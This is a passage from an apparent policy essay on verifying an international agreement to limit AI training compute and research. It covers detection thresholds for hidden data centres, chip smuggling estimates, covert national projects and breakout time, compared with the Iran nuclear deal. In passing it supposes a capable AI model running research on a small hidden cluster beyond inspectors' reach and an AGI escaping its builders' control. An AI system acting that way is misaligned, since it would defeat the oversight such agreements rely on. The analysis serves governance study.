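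Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially. That is plausible for gains that would have come from larger training runs. But the gains they describe are already available in runs of about 10²² FLOP. The draft agreement with the 16-chip rule would monitor training runs only from 10²² FLOP and ban them above 10²⁴, so law-abiding developers would keep all of the transformer's gains so far.

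### Progress without large experiments

The leading companies behave as though large experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Ideas that work in a small test often fail in a large one, and others look unremarkable until somebody tries them at scale. Researchers who could run only small tests would therefore have trouble recognising the best ideas.

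Inventing a method can take very little computing, though. Barnett examined the original experiments behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of their time. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Almost any proposed limit on computing would therefore have allowed one of the decade's most valuable innovations.

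This count understates the computing power that innovation required, because it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at scale. It also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers with little computing power would presumably use it more carefully than these researchers did. The amount of hardware used to develop each new method has roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

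The timing of a freeze on AI computing power may matter as much as its strictness. One forecaster used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of stopping the growth of the world's AI computing power while research continued. In the model, a freeze at the start of 2027 delayed the first AI that could fully automate programming from 2030 to 2039. A freeze two years later delayed it by only about a year, because by then researchers already had most of the chips they needed.

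AI systems can also do some of the research. Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, and Barnett writes that a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A model that was good enough at research could keep improving algorithms on a small hidden cluster, without human experts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still often fail at complicated debugging. They may be well suited to improving training data, since that work is largely a matter of trying different selections of text and measuring the results.

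Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could speed up with no increase in staff or chips, which is roughly the situation an agreement would create. By their rough calculation, this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and below the threshold, progress on fixed resources continues but gradually slows. They think the figure has been rising, so an agreement would be much harder to make work if it came into force after AI had crossed the threshold.

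Nobody has observed algorithmic progress under a ban, so any rate is a guess. For an agreement that restricts only chips, 1.5-fold a year is a reasonable one. That is close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same figure from Gundlach's work on small-scale training. The true rate could be lower, because those gains came from many researchers who published openly and could test their ideas in bigger runs. It could be higher if AI systems took over the research. The table shows how much the rate matters.

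| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until the H100-equivalents needed fall tenfold | Years until they fall a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1-fold | 24 | 48 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 2 |

In the earlier example, a hundredfold fall would cut the requirement from 8,000 H100-equivalents to 80. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would delay this by about seven years. Slowing it to 1.1-fold would delay this by more than forty years, but a limit on chips alone probably could not slow progress that much.

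### Who benefits from falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more actors afford to build an AI of a given ability. The performance effect lets each actor build a better AI with the resources it already has. Laggards reach old capabilities more cheaply, while the leaders use the same improvements to reach new ones. The leaders can therefore stay ahead, and they usually reach a dangerous capability first.

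A restraint agreement upsets this pattern, because leaders who obey it stop advancing while cheats and outsiders catch up, and the leaders have no stronger AI to detect them or defend against them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) gives an example of how much computing a developer with fewer chips can save. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips and was no more capable. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and its chief executive still named the ban on advanced chips as the company's main problem.

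Some of the performance effect would also remain under a legal limit on training. If the largest legal training run stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, the best legal AI still improves as methods do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that models at its limit could be much more capable by the time it came into force. It would let the parties change the limit, but each time they lowered it, they would have to inspect smaller groups of chips and forbid more ordinary uses. Barnett thinks controlling chips would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous AI.

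### Restricting research

The draft agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods could undo its limits on chips. It would likewise prohibit research that makes cheating easier, such as ways to spread one training run over many small sites. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

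*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways for one government to check that another is enforcing such a ban. At known AI companies, resident inspectors could watch daily operations, as they have at American nuclear power stations since 1978. AI programs could read the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing.

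Inspectors could also check every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still invent something on a small cluster, but it couldn't use the invention on a large monitored one. If many inventions show their value only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, that is a serious obstacle for the group.

Scher would rely mainly on informants and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in their cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Inspectors could also interview scientists, as they may under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets members request an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has done so.

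Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the tens of thousands, which is few enough to monitor. A government that recruited many of the best for a secret programme might struggle to hide their absence, and prison sentences and social stigma would deter most of the others. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level but calls this speculative. The estimate probably holds better for companies and universities than for a government that breaks the agreement deliberately, since that government would not prosecute its own scientists.

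Most of these methods also assume that people do the research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects it to get worse once AI can do research well. A hidden cluster of eight H100s is already too small for any known method to find reliably. If a capable model running on it did the research, there might be few scientists to interview and few potential informants. The one advantage is that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

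Those objections are serious. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate work. Restrictions on research have precedents. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret by default, and ethics boards review experiments on people before they begin. But weapon design is a narrow subject, whereas AI methods overlap with much of ordinary computing. A ban would affect many scientists with no interest in AGI, who would have to trust the inspectors' judgement about what their work might lead to.

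Even honest inspectors would find it hard to decide what counts as AI research. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list took a negligible amount of compute to develop, and several were faster ways to do the same calculation. It is unclear whether a ban should cover writing a program that uses a chip's memory more efficiently, or cleaning a large collection of text, which may have contributed more to recent progress than new model designs. Scher deliberately leaves open what an agreement should prohibit, and notes that what a piece of research will make possible is inherently hard to predict. A ban broad enough to cover the important work would also stop a lot of harmless work and lose support.

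A sudden discovery could defeat even a well-drafted ban. Gundlach and colleagues find that a few large changes account for most of the progress they can explain, so the average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year. An agreement might hold the rate at 1.1-fold for a decade, and then one new design could undo decades' worth of safety. Research restrictions make this less likely, because fewer people would be looking for new designs. Someone who found such a design on a small cluster might also not realise how important it was.

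The discovery might not resemble current AI research. Scher expects that academics with few resources would progress slowly if at all, unless they found a new approach, and rules based on known methods might not cover such an approach. Reasoning models are a less radical change that has already happened. They work through a problem at length before answering, so they gain ability from computing power used after training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. A limit on training does not restrict this extra computing, so if it ever made a legal model dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

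## How small a secret project can be before it escapes detection

Inspectors can enforce rules on training, research and use only for computers they know about. A government that meant to cheat would use computers they don't know about, so an agreement depends on how small a project has to be before inspectors miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call this size the enforcement breaking point, the amount of computing power below which a given enforcement measure stops working. Each measure has its own breaking point, and as dangerous AI takes less computing power to build, the agreement fails as soon as the first measure does.

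Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control anyone with enough chips to break it. Inspectors therefore have three tasks: keeping the use of monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding existing undeclared chips. They found that eight earlier proposals focus more on the first task than on the other two.

Once chips are in a monitored building, inspectors can install cameras, measure how much electricity and data the machines use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power and make sure it stays off. These checks work chip by chip, so they stay just as effective when a dangerous AI needs a thousand chips instead of a million, though they become more expensive because more owners have enough chips to build one.

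New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because very few companies can make them. ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they use. If inspectors lost track of the supply, governments could halt production. MIRI adds that China has its own emerging supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, stealing enough of them in transit becomes easier. Eventually a secret factory might also become practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

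Undeclared chips are the hardest problem, because inspectors have to look for something that may not exist. Big data centres stand out because they use a lot of power and need unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like any other commercial building, and one with 100 is about the size of a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. There may be about 300 to 1,300 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

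Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site can escape detection if it has fewer than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody is trying to hide it. If somebody is, they say, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 with full confidence, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 threshold rests on a single study that used public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine satellite images with informants and intercepted messages. The true threshold could therefore be well above or below 10,000.

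The amount of computing a secret project can hide could also grow. Satellites detect a building and its cooling, so the limit is about 10 megawatts of power. If chips keep doing 1.34 times as much work per watt each year, 10 megawatts will run about 43,000 H100-equivalents after five years. But a secret project could benefit only if it obtained new chips. If inspectors track new chips successfully, the project will have only the chips it hid before the agreement began.

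### The missing chips

How much a government could hide depends on how well others know where the chips are now. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are somewhere in China, and 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. However, Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. It looked only at large sites and used only public sources, so governments with inspectors and sales records could presumably find many more chips.

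Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is generous, because one actor would have to own every missing chip to reach it, but it is a hundred times the size at which detection starts to fail.

American export controls give some idea of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

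Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first started from publicly alleged cases of diversion, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In another, reporters found that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only 86,000 at the cloud company's sites. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggled chips, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

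The other method, which gave 700,000, was to estimate how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sells. The two results support each other only modestly because both rely on mostly the same press investigations. Two earlier estimates by other analysts were somewhat lower but within Epoch AI's range.

Smuggled chips may not be hidden. Selling them is legal inside China, and reporters found dealers by looking at online shops. Many orders were for a few hundred chips, so much of the total is probably spread across ordinary companies. The Chinese government also had no reason to help enforce American law, but it would have promised to help enforce an agreement. That help would make inspections much more effective against private smugglers, but not if the government itself were cheating, because it could collect the scattered chips more easily than anyone else.

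Still, hundreds of thousands of chips went missing while one of the world's most powerful governments was trying to control them. MIRI's governance team guesses that inspectors would fail to find between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents under the much stricter agreement it proposes, but says that nobody knows. It expects the number to fall over time, because inspectors would keep looking and chips eventually wear out. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, since catching a regular smuggler often exposes earlier shipments. Late discovery would also be enough for an AI agreement, if it came before the cheat finished training.

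### How long the margin lasts

Suppose, purely for illustration, that training a dangerous AI takes 1,000,000 H100-equivalents for three months, and that inspectors find every cluster larger than 10,000. The largest project that could escape detection would then be 100 times too small. Better algorithms would use up this margin in about 4 years if their efficiency tripled every year, 11 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year, and 48 years if it grew 1.1-fold. If concealment allowed clusters of up to 100,000 to escape detection, the margin would be only tenfold and would last half as long.

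The example so far assumes that a secret project would have to train its AI in three months, but a project could also use fewer chips for longer. Without better algorithms, 10,000 chips would need 25 years to do the work that a million chips do in three months, and few governments would wait that long. A three-year run is easier to imagine. It does twelve times as much work as a three-month run on the same chips, so it could start once better algorithms had cut the computation required by a factor of about 8.

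| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until a three-month run could start | Years until a three-year run could start | Years until a three-year run could finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| 1.1-fold | 48 | 22 | 25 |

When algorithms improve quickly, a long training run is pointless. At threefold progress, a project that waited for better methods and then trained for three months would finish about half a year before one that had started early. At 1.1-fold progress, the project that starts early finishes in about half the time. Restrictions on research therefore gain less time than the simple calculation suggests, because a cheat can partly make up for old methods by training for longer. However, the machines would have to keep working for three years, and inspectors or informants could discover them during that time.

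Chip wear could help inspectors a good deal, but MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last. If a hidden cluster lost a tenth of its chips every year and could not replace them, the losses would almost exactly cancel a 1.1-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, and the project would never catch up. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, the same losses would extend the 11-year margin only to about 15 years.

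The signatories might not notice that the margin had run out. If legal research has mostly stopped, nobody outside the secret project knows what 10,000 chips can do with the latest methods. One suggestion is for an international authority to run its own closely supervised project, with only as many chips as it thinks a cheat might have. MIRI has mixed feelings about this. Companies similarly hire people to attack their own computers, which is good practice, but the authority would be developing the methods that the agreement exists to prevent.

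Once the margin was gone, inspectors could no longer be confident of finding a secret project in time. The agreement could not reliably prevent projects of that size, so it would depend on the parties choosing not to run them.

### Estimates of a secret national project

*AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is accompanied by some of the most detailed work on how such a project might go. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and delay superintelligence until 2040, a course the group recommends and calls Plan A. A supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the agreement, while the United States enforces Plan A's policies well. According to a passage quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, the effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the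 world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the median share at roughly 0.5 percent and suggests that a secret American project could probably divert about as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes inspectors missing 1.5 percent of all chips. This is slightly above the supplement's range, so it is better read as a bad case than as the expected one.

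A secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents is far larger than Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point of 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how small a single site must be to look like any other building, whereas the forecasters estimated how many chips a determined government could remove from the records before an agreement began. The forecasters' figure also does not account for the chance that inspectors find the project later, and it is for a world with far more chips than today's, in which 1.5 million is a small share.

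The forecasters expect the project to progress slowly because it would have little computing power. In one branch of the scenario it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. With one two-hundredth of everyone else's research computing, the project can run far fewer experiments and cannot test its ideas at the largest scale. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the group's calculation, the hidden 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage.

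A rough calculation gives a similar answer. It assumes that a dangerous AI takes as much computing power as the whole world has when the agreement begins. A secret project with 1.5 percent of that has 67 times too little, and would need about 10 years to make up the difference if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year. A project with 0.5 percent would need 13 years. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the two projects would need about 4 and 5 years. If a dangerous AI took only a tenth of the world's computing power, the project with 0.5 percent would need about 7 years even at the slower rate. The forecasters' decade is therefore plausible, but only if algorithms improve slowly and the secret project starts far behind.

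*Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the signatories to act, at around 20 percent in the first ten years. Spread evenly, that is about a 2.2 percent chance of failure each year from secret projects alone. If the rate stayed there, the agreement would have a one-in-three chance of surviving secret projects for fifty years, which is longer than Plan A needs it to last.

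### Leaked algorithms

The weakest point in the estimate is the assumption about algorithms. Plan A would make most research public so that outsiders could check whether companies and governments were managing the risks well. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that secret projects would then get the published algorithms too. The plan would therefore limit algorithmic progress and let legal AI improve mainly by adding chips, because a secret project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm.

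Critics doubt that limits on hardware are enough. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other, as the United States has done with military radar. Another critic compared the secret project's hardware to a human brain, which by one estimate performs about as many operations per second as a single H100. If an algorithm as efficient as the brain exists, a project that had it and 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million copies of something with human abilities, and would not need ten years.

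These objections show that the estimate depends on nobody finding such an algorithm, but they don't show that anyone will find one soon. A defender of the plan replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would leave little for a small laboratory to discover. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share for the past decade, but their finding is weak evidence about a method unlike any that researchers have tried.

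Secrecy has its own drawbacks. According to a reply defending the plan, restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another commenter noticed that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories but kept the results from everyone else, both governments would know about any extremely efficient algorithm the researchers found, and each could run it without the other finding out. Keeping the algorithm from the public would leave only these two governments able to cheat, but they would also have the most hidden chips.

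*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives rough guesses for three policies. It assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, and that a spy could benefit from that compute only by stealing finished models.

| Policy | What outsiders can see | Share of progress a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches governments and the public |
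| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Almost all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports from auditors who work in isolation | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | An occasional yes-or-no signal | 7% | 0% |

On these figures, a secret project gets more than five times as much help when research is published as it does under the strictest secrecy. But publishing also lets people outside the laboratories see whether the agreement is being run sensibly. The better policy depends mostly on the size of the secret projects. If they have only a few thousand chips, they can do little with the published methods for many years, but if they have a million, the leaks could be disastrous.

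### What inspections reveal

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to reveal cheating also reveals military secrets, which a rival could use in a war. A state that intends to comply may therefore still refuse to let inspectors in. In 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. The problem is worst when the two uses look alike and the technology is found throughout the economy and the armed forces, since inspectors then have to look closely at almost everything. AI chips fit this description well, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions, plan air strikes or train a forbidden model.

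According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were divided on a comprehensive nuclear test ban only by how many inspections each country would allow per year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviet Union, which suspected them of wanting to spy, offered no more than three. Neither side gave way, and the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, but left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could have a similar gap if governments accepted limits on the large data centres that satellites can see but refused to open smaller buildings to inspectors.

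Engineers are trying to design inspections that expose less confidential data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Each device would record hashes of all the data that passed through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them, which a secure facility would check for violations while keeping it confidential. This would make it hard to use the results of undeclared work without leaving a trace.

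If such devices work, they could remove much of the objection to monitoring declared data centres, but they would not help find undeclared ones, where detection fails first. To look for those, inspectors need the right to enter buildings whose owners say they contain no AI chips. Some of these would be military bases or intelligence agencies, where even a government with no secret AI project would have many other secrets to protect.

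MIRI's governance team thinks governments would accept even this if they understood the danger. It imagines leaders threatening to destroy a reluctant country's AI infrastructure unless the country proves to them that it has stopped. That might work against a weak country. But the United States and China could each answer such a threat with nuclear weapons, so neither could force the other to open its bases. They would have to agree on how much uncertainty each would accept.

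## How quickly a party could leave an agreement and build

A government that wants to build AGI can openly withdraw from the agreement, send the inspectors home and use every data centre in the country. Unlike a secret project, this can succeed even if everybody sees it, as long as nobody can stop it in time. The important measure is therefore the breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to build it.

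A breakout time protects the other parties only if it is longer than they need to notice the decision to build, agree on a response and carry it out. The decision is easy to notice if a government announces its withdrawal before it starts work. But a government could also prepare in secret and withdraw once most of the work was done, so its announcement would leave the others little time to respond.

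### The one-year target in the Iran deal

Diplomats have already built an agreement around a breakout time, which in nuclear diplomacy usually means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In the 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes an American official who called breakout time a useful way to put numbers on negotiating goals.

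Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium with less than 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, so its breakout time depends on how many centrifuges it has, how good they are, and how much partly enriched uranium it can start from.

The deal limited all of these. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), Iran could install 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type and use 5,060 of them for enrichment. It could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent, keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, or accumulate enriched uranium with more advanced centrifuges. Before the deal, Iran had a stockpile of 10,000 kilograms and a breakout time of two to three months, according to an overview from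 Senator Manchin's office. The deal raised the breakout time to at least a year for its first decade.

A rough calculation shows how the limits kept Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that from natural uranium takes roughly 4,700 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work, and 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges do 4,000 to 4,600 units a year. If Iran used its permitted stockpile first, it would get about a quarter of the material for less than a tenth of the work and could finish in 10 to 12 months. With its earlier stockpile of 10,000 kilograms, the same centrifuges would have needed only about four months. Limiting centrifuges alone would therefore have achieved much less.

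The one-year figure was for an open departure, since it assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The American government thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, which the estimate left out. In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought that the other steps needed to build a bomb would also take about a year, and that Iran could do them while it enriched the uranium.

### From one year to one week

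President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later, Iran began to breach the deal's limits in steps about 60 days apart. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists these steps. Iran first exceeded the stockpile limit, then enriched uranium to a higher purity, then used advanced centrifuges, then restarted enrichment at Fordow, an underground site. In January 2020 it dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring the deal required.

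| Date | Estimated time to make enough uranium for one bomb |
| --- | --- |
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| While the limits held | about 12 months |
| December 2020 | 3 to 4 months |
| March 2022 | as little as one week |
| May 2025 | probably less than one week |

Part of this change was permanent. The Arms Control Association (2022) thought that Iran could undo most of its breaches within about three months. But Iran's engineers had learned from running advanced centrifuges, and American officials said that even a full return to the old limits would have left Iran with a breakout time of less than a year.

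In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Before the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, believes the material is still in the country. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

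The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and started a longer war. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported in May that American intelligence estimated Iran would need up to a year to build a complete weapon, the same as after the first attack. In a memorandum with the United States in June, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped without a settlement, and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that Iran refused to send any of its enriched uranium abroad. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors. American and Iranian officials have both said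 that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but the inspectors cannot check this.

A supporter of the deal can say that the limits worked until politics ended them. Iran's breakout time stayed at about 12 months for as long as it kept to the limits, which it did for a year after the United States left. A critic can reply that even well-designed limits are not durable if one change of president can end them.

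The critic can add that the limits were due to lapse anyway. They began to expire in January 2026, and after 15 years no physical limits on enrichment would have remained. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated that Iran's breakout time would have fallen to four months by the deal's thirteenth year, even if everybody complied. Before it saw Iran's enrichment plan, the institute had estimated six months.

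The critic is right about durability, but the deal did give the warning its designers wanted. About 17 months after inspectors confirmed the first breaches, in July 2019, the estimate was three to four months. It reached a week 15 months later. Other governments could watch nearly all of this. They had time to respond but could not agree on how, and the military response came six years after the first breach. The bombing then gained up to a year, about as much as the deal had, but it left inspectors knowing much less.

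A notice period gives little protection if a party can build what the agreement bans in less time. In autumn 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear programme reassured the press that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to build nuclear weapons, would allow 90 days for talks. At the time, Iran could have made enough uranium for a bomb in about a week. The four months' notice that Finke recommends for an AI agreement would have the same weakness if any party could build AGI in three months.

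### A world in which everyone can rebuild

Iran's leaders had hoped that a short breakout time would protect them. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) traces how they tried to use this capability after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Iranian officials threatened to build a bomb if Israel attacked certain targets. The prospect of a larger nuclear programme probably made Washington more cautious for a few months, but it never restrained Israel. The threats peaked in April and May 2024. Iran then made fewer of them, while its scientists secretly did more of the research needed for a bomb. That research became an important reason for Israel's attack in 2025.

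The attack may have weakened the case for restraint inside Iran, because a state that is bombed despite holding back has less reason to hold back again. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said on television in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. His statement does not establish what the government will do.

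Iran faced two enemies that already had nuclear weapons. Strategists have long argued about a different case, in which every country has given up its nuclear weapons but many could rebuild them. The American writer Jonathan Schell proposed such a world in *The Abolition* (1984). He thought the ability to rebuild would deter cheating, because a country that secretly made a few bombs would soon face others that had made their own. He also wanted states to keep defences, so that a handful of hidden bombs would be of little use.

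Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of deterrence, thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than the present one. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) he described a dozen countries with plans to rebuild at short notice and to strike each other's nuclear facilities first. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding. Charles Glaser, a political scientist, had similarly warned in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that a crisis between disarmed powers could set off a race to rearm. Kenneth Waltz, who usually thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, called the mere ability to build them "at best a shaky deterrent". Michael Mazarr, however, thought the threat to arm could still deter.

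The dispute depends on whether the country that rebuilds first gains anything by doing so. In the world Schell describes, it gains little because the others can still rebuild. Schelling assumed that it could use its first few bombs to threaten the others or to destroy their factories before they finished. Schell's deterrent therefore works only if the ability to rebuild would survive an attack, and factories are much harder to hide than submarines.

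Making everyone's breakout time longer would give a crisis time to pass and let diplomats find out whether a rival had really started to build. But it would not reduce the faster country's lead. If two countries start together and one needs 20 percent less time, it finishes about ten weeks ahead when the slower one needs a year, and about seven months ahead when the slower one needs three years.

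Schell's mechanism is less convincing for AI. When a country rebuilds its nuclear weapons in response to cheating, it restores a balance that both sides understand. If AGI might escape its builders' control, a country that answers a rival's AGI project with its own adds another chance of catastrophe. The threat of a second project could still deter a rival that cared mainly about being first, but it would make less sense the more seriously everyone took the danger. Schelling's fear applies better to AI, because a country that believed AGI would give it a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to start early and to attack the other side's data centres.

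### Skills that fade and files that don't

Both sides of that debate assumed that disarmed countries would remain able to build. Two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, questioned this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers from American weapons laboratories and found that much of what the designers knew was tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and rarely write down. A designer has to judge, for example, when to trust a computer simulation. If countries stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the experienced designers would retire without training anyone, and their successors would have to work out much of this knowledge for themselves.

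Past nuclear programmes give the idea some support. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the first American bomb design, yet the Soviet Union still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain needed more than five, although British scientists had worked on the American project. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so missing skill explains only part of the delays. Iran, a more recent example, stopped its weapons programme in 2003. Two decades later, American officials said new research there could "shrink the knowledge gap". IAEA reports indicate that Iran still has no workable weapon design.

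AI knowledge probably fades more slowly. Researchers have published many of the important methods, and the rest is mostly in computer code, which people can copy perfectly and keep for decades. A trained model can also be stored as a file containing its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without knowing how its developers made it. A country that stored the weights of its best model would still have a working copy after every engineer who built it had retired.

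Some of the skill in AI is still tacit. Few people have kept a hundred thousand chips working together for months or found out why an expensive training run was going wrong. Those who have would find other jobs during a long halt, and a government that wanted to resume would have to find them again or train replacements. However, existing models can help researchers with this sort of work, so a country that kept its models would also keep part of its engineers' skill. The loss of tacit knowledge might delay an AI breakout by months, but it would be risky to count on a delay of years.

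### A breakout time for AI

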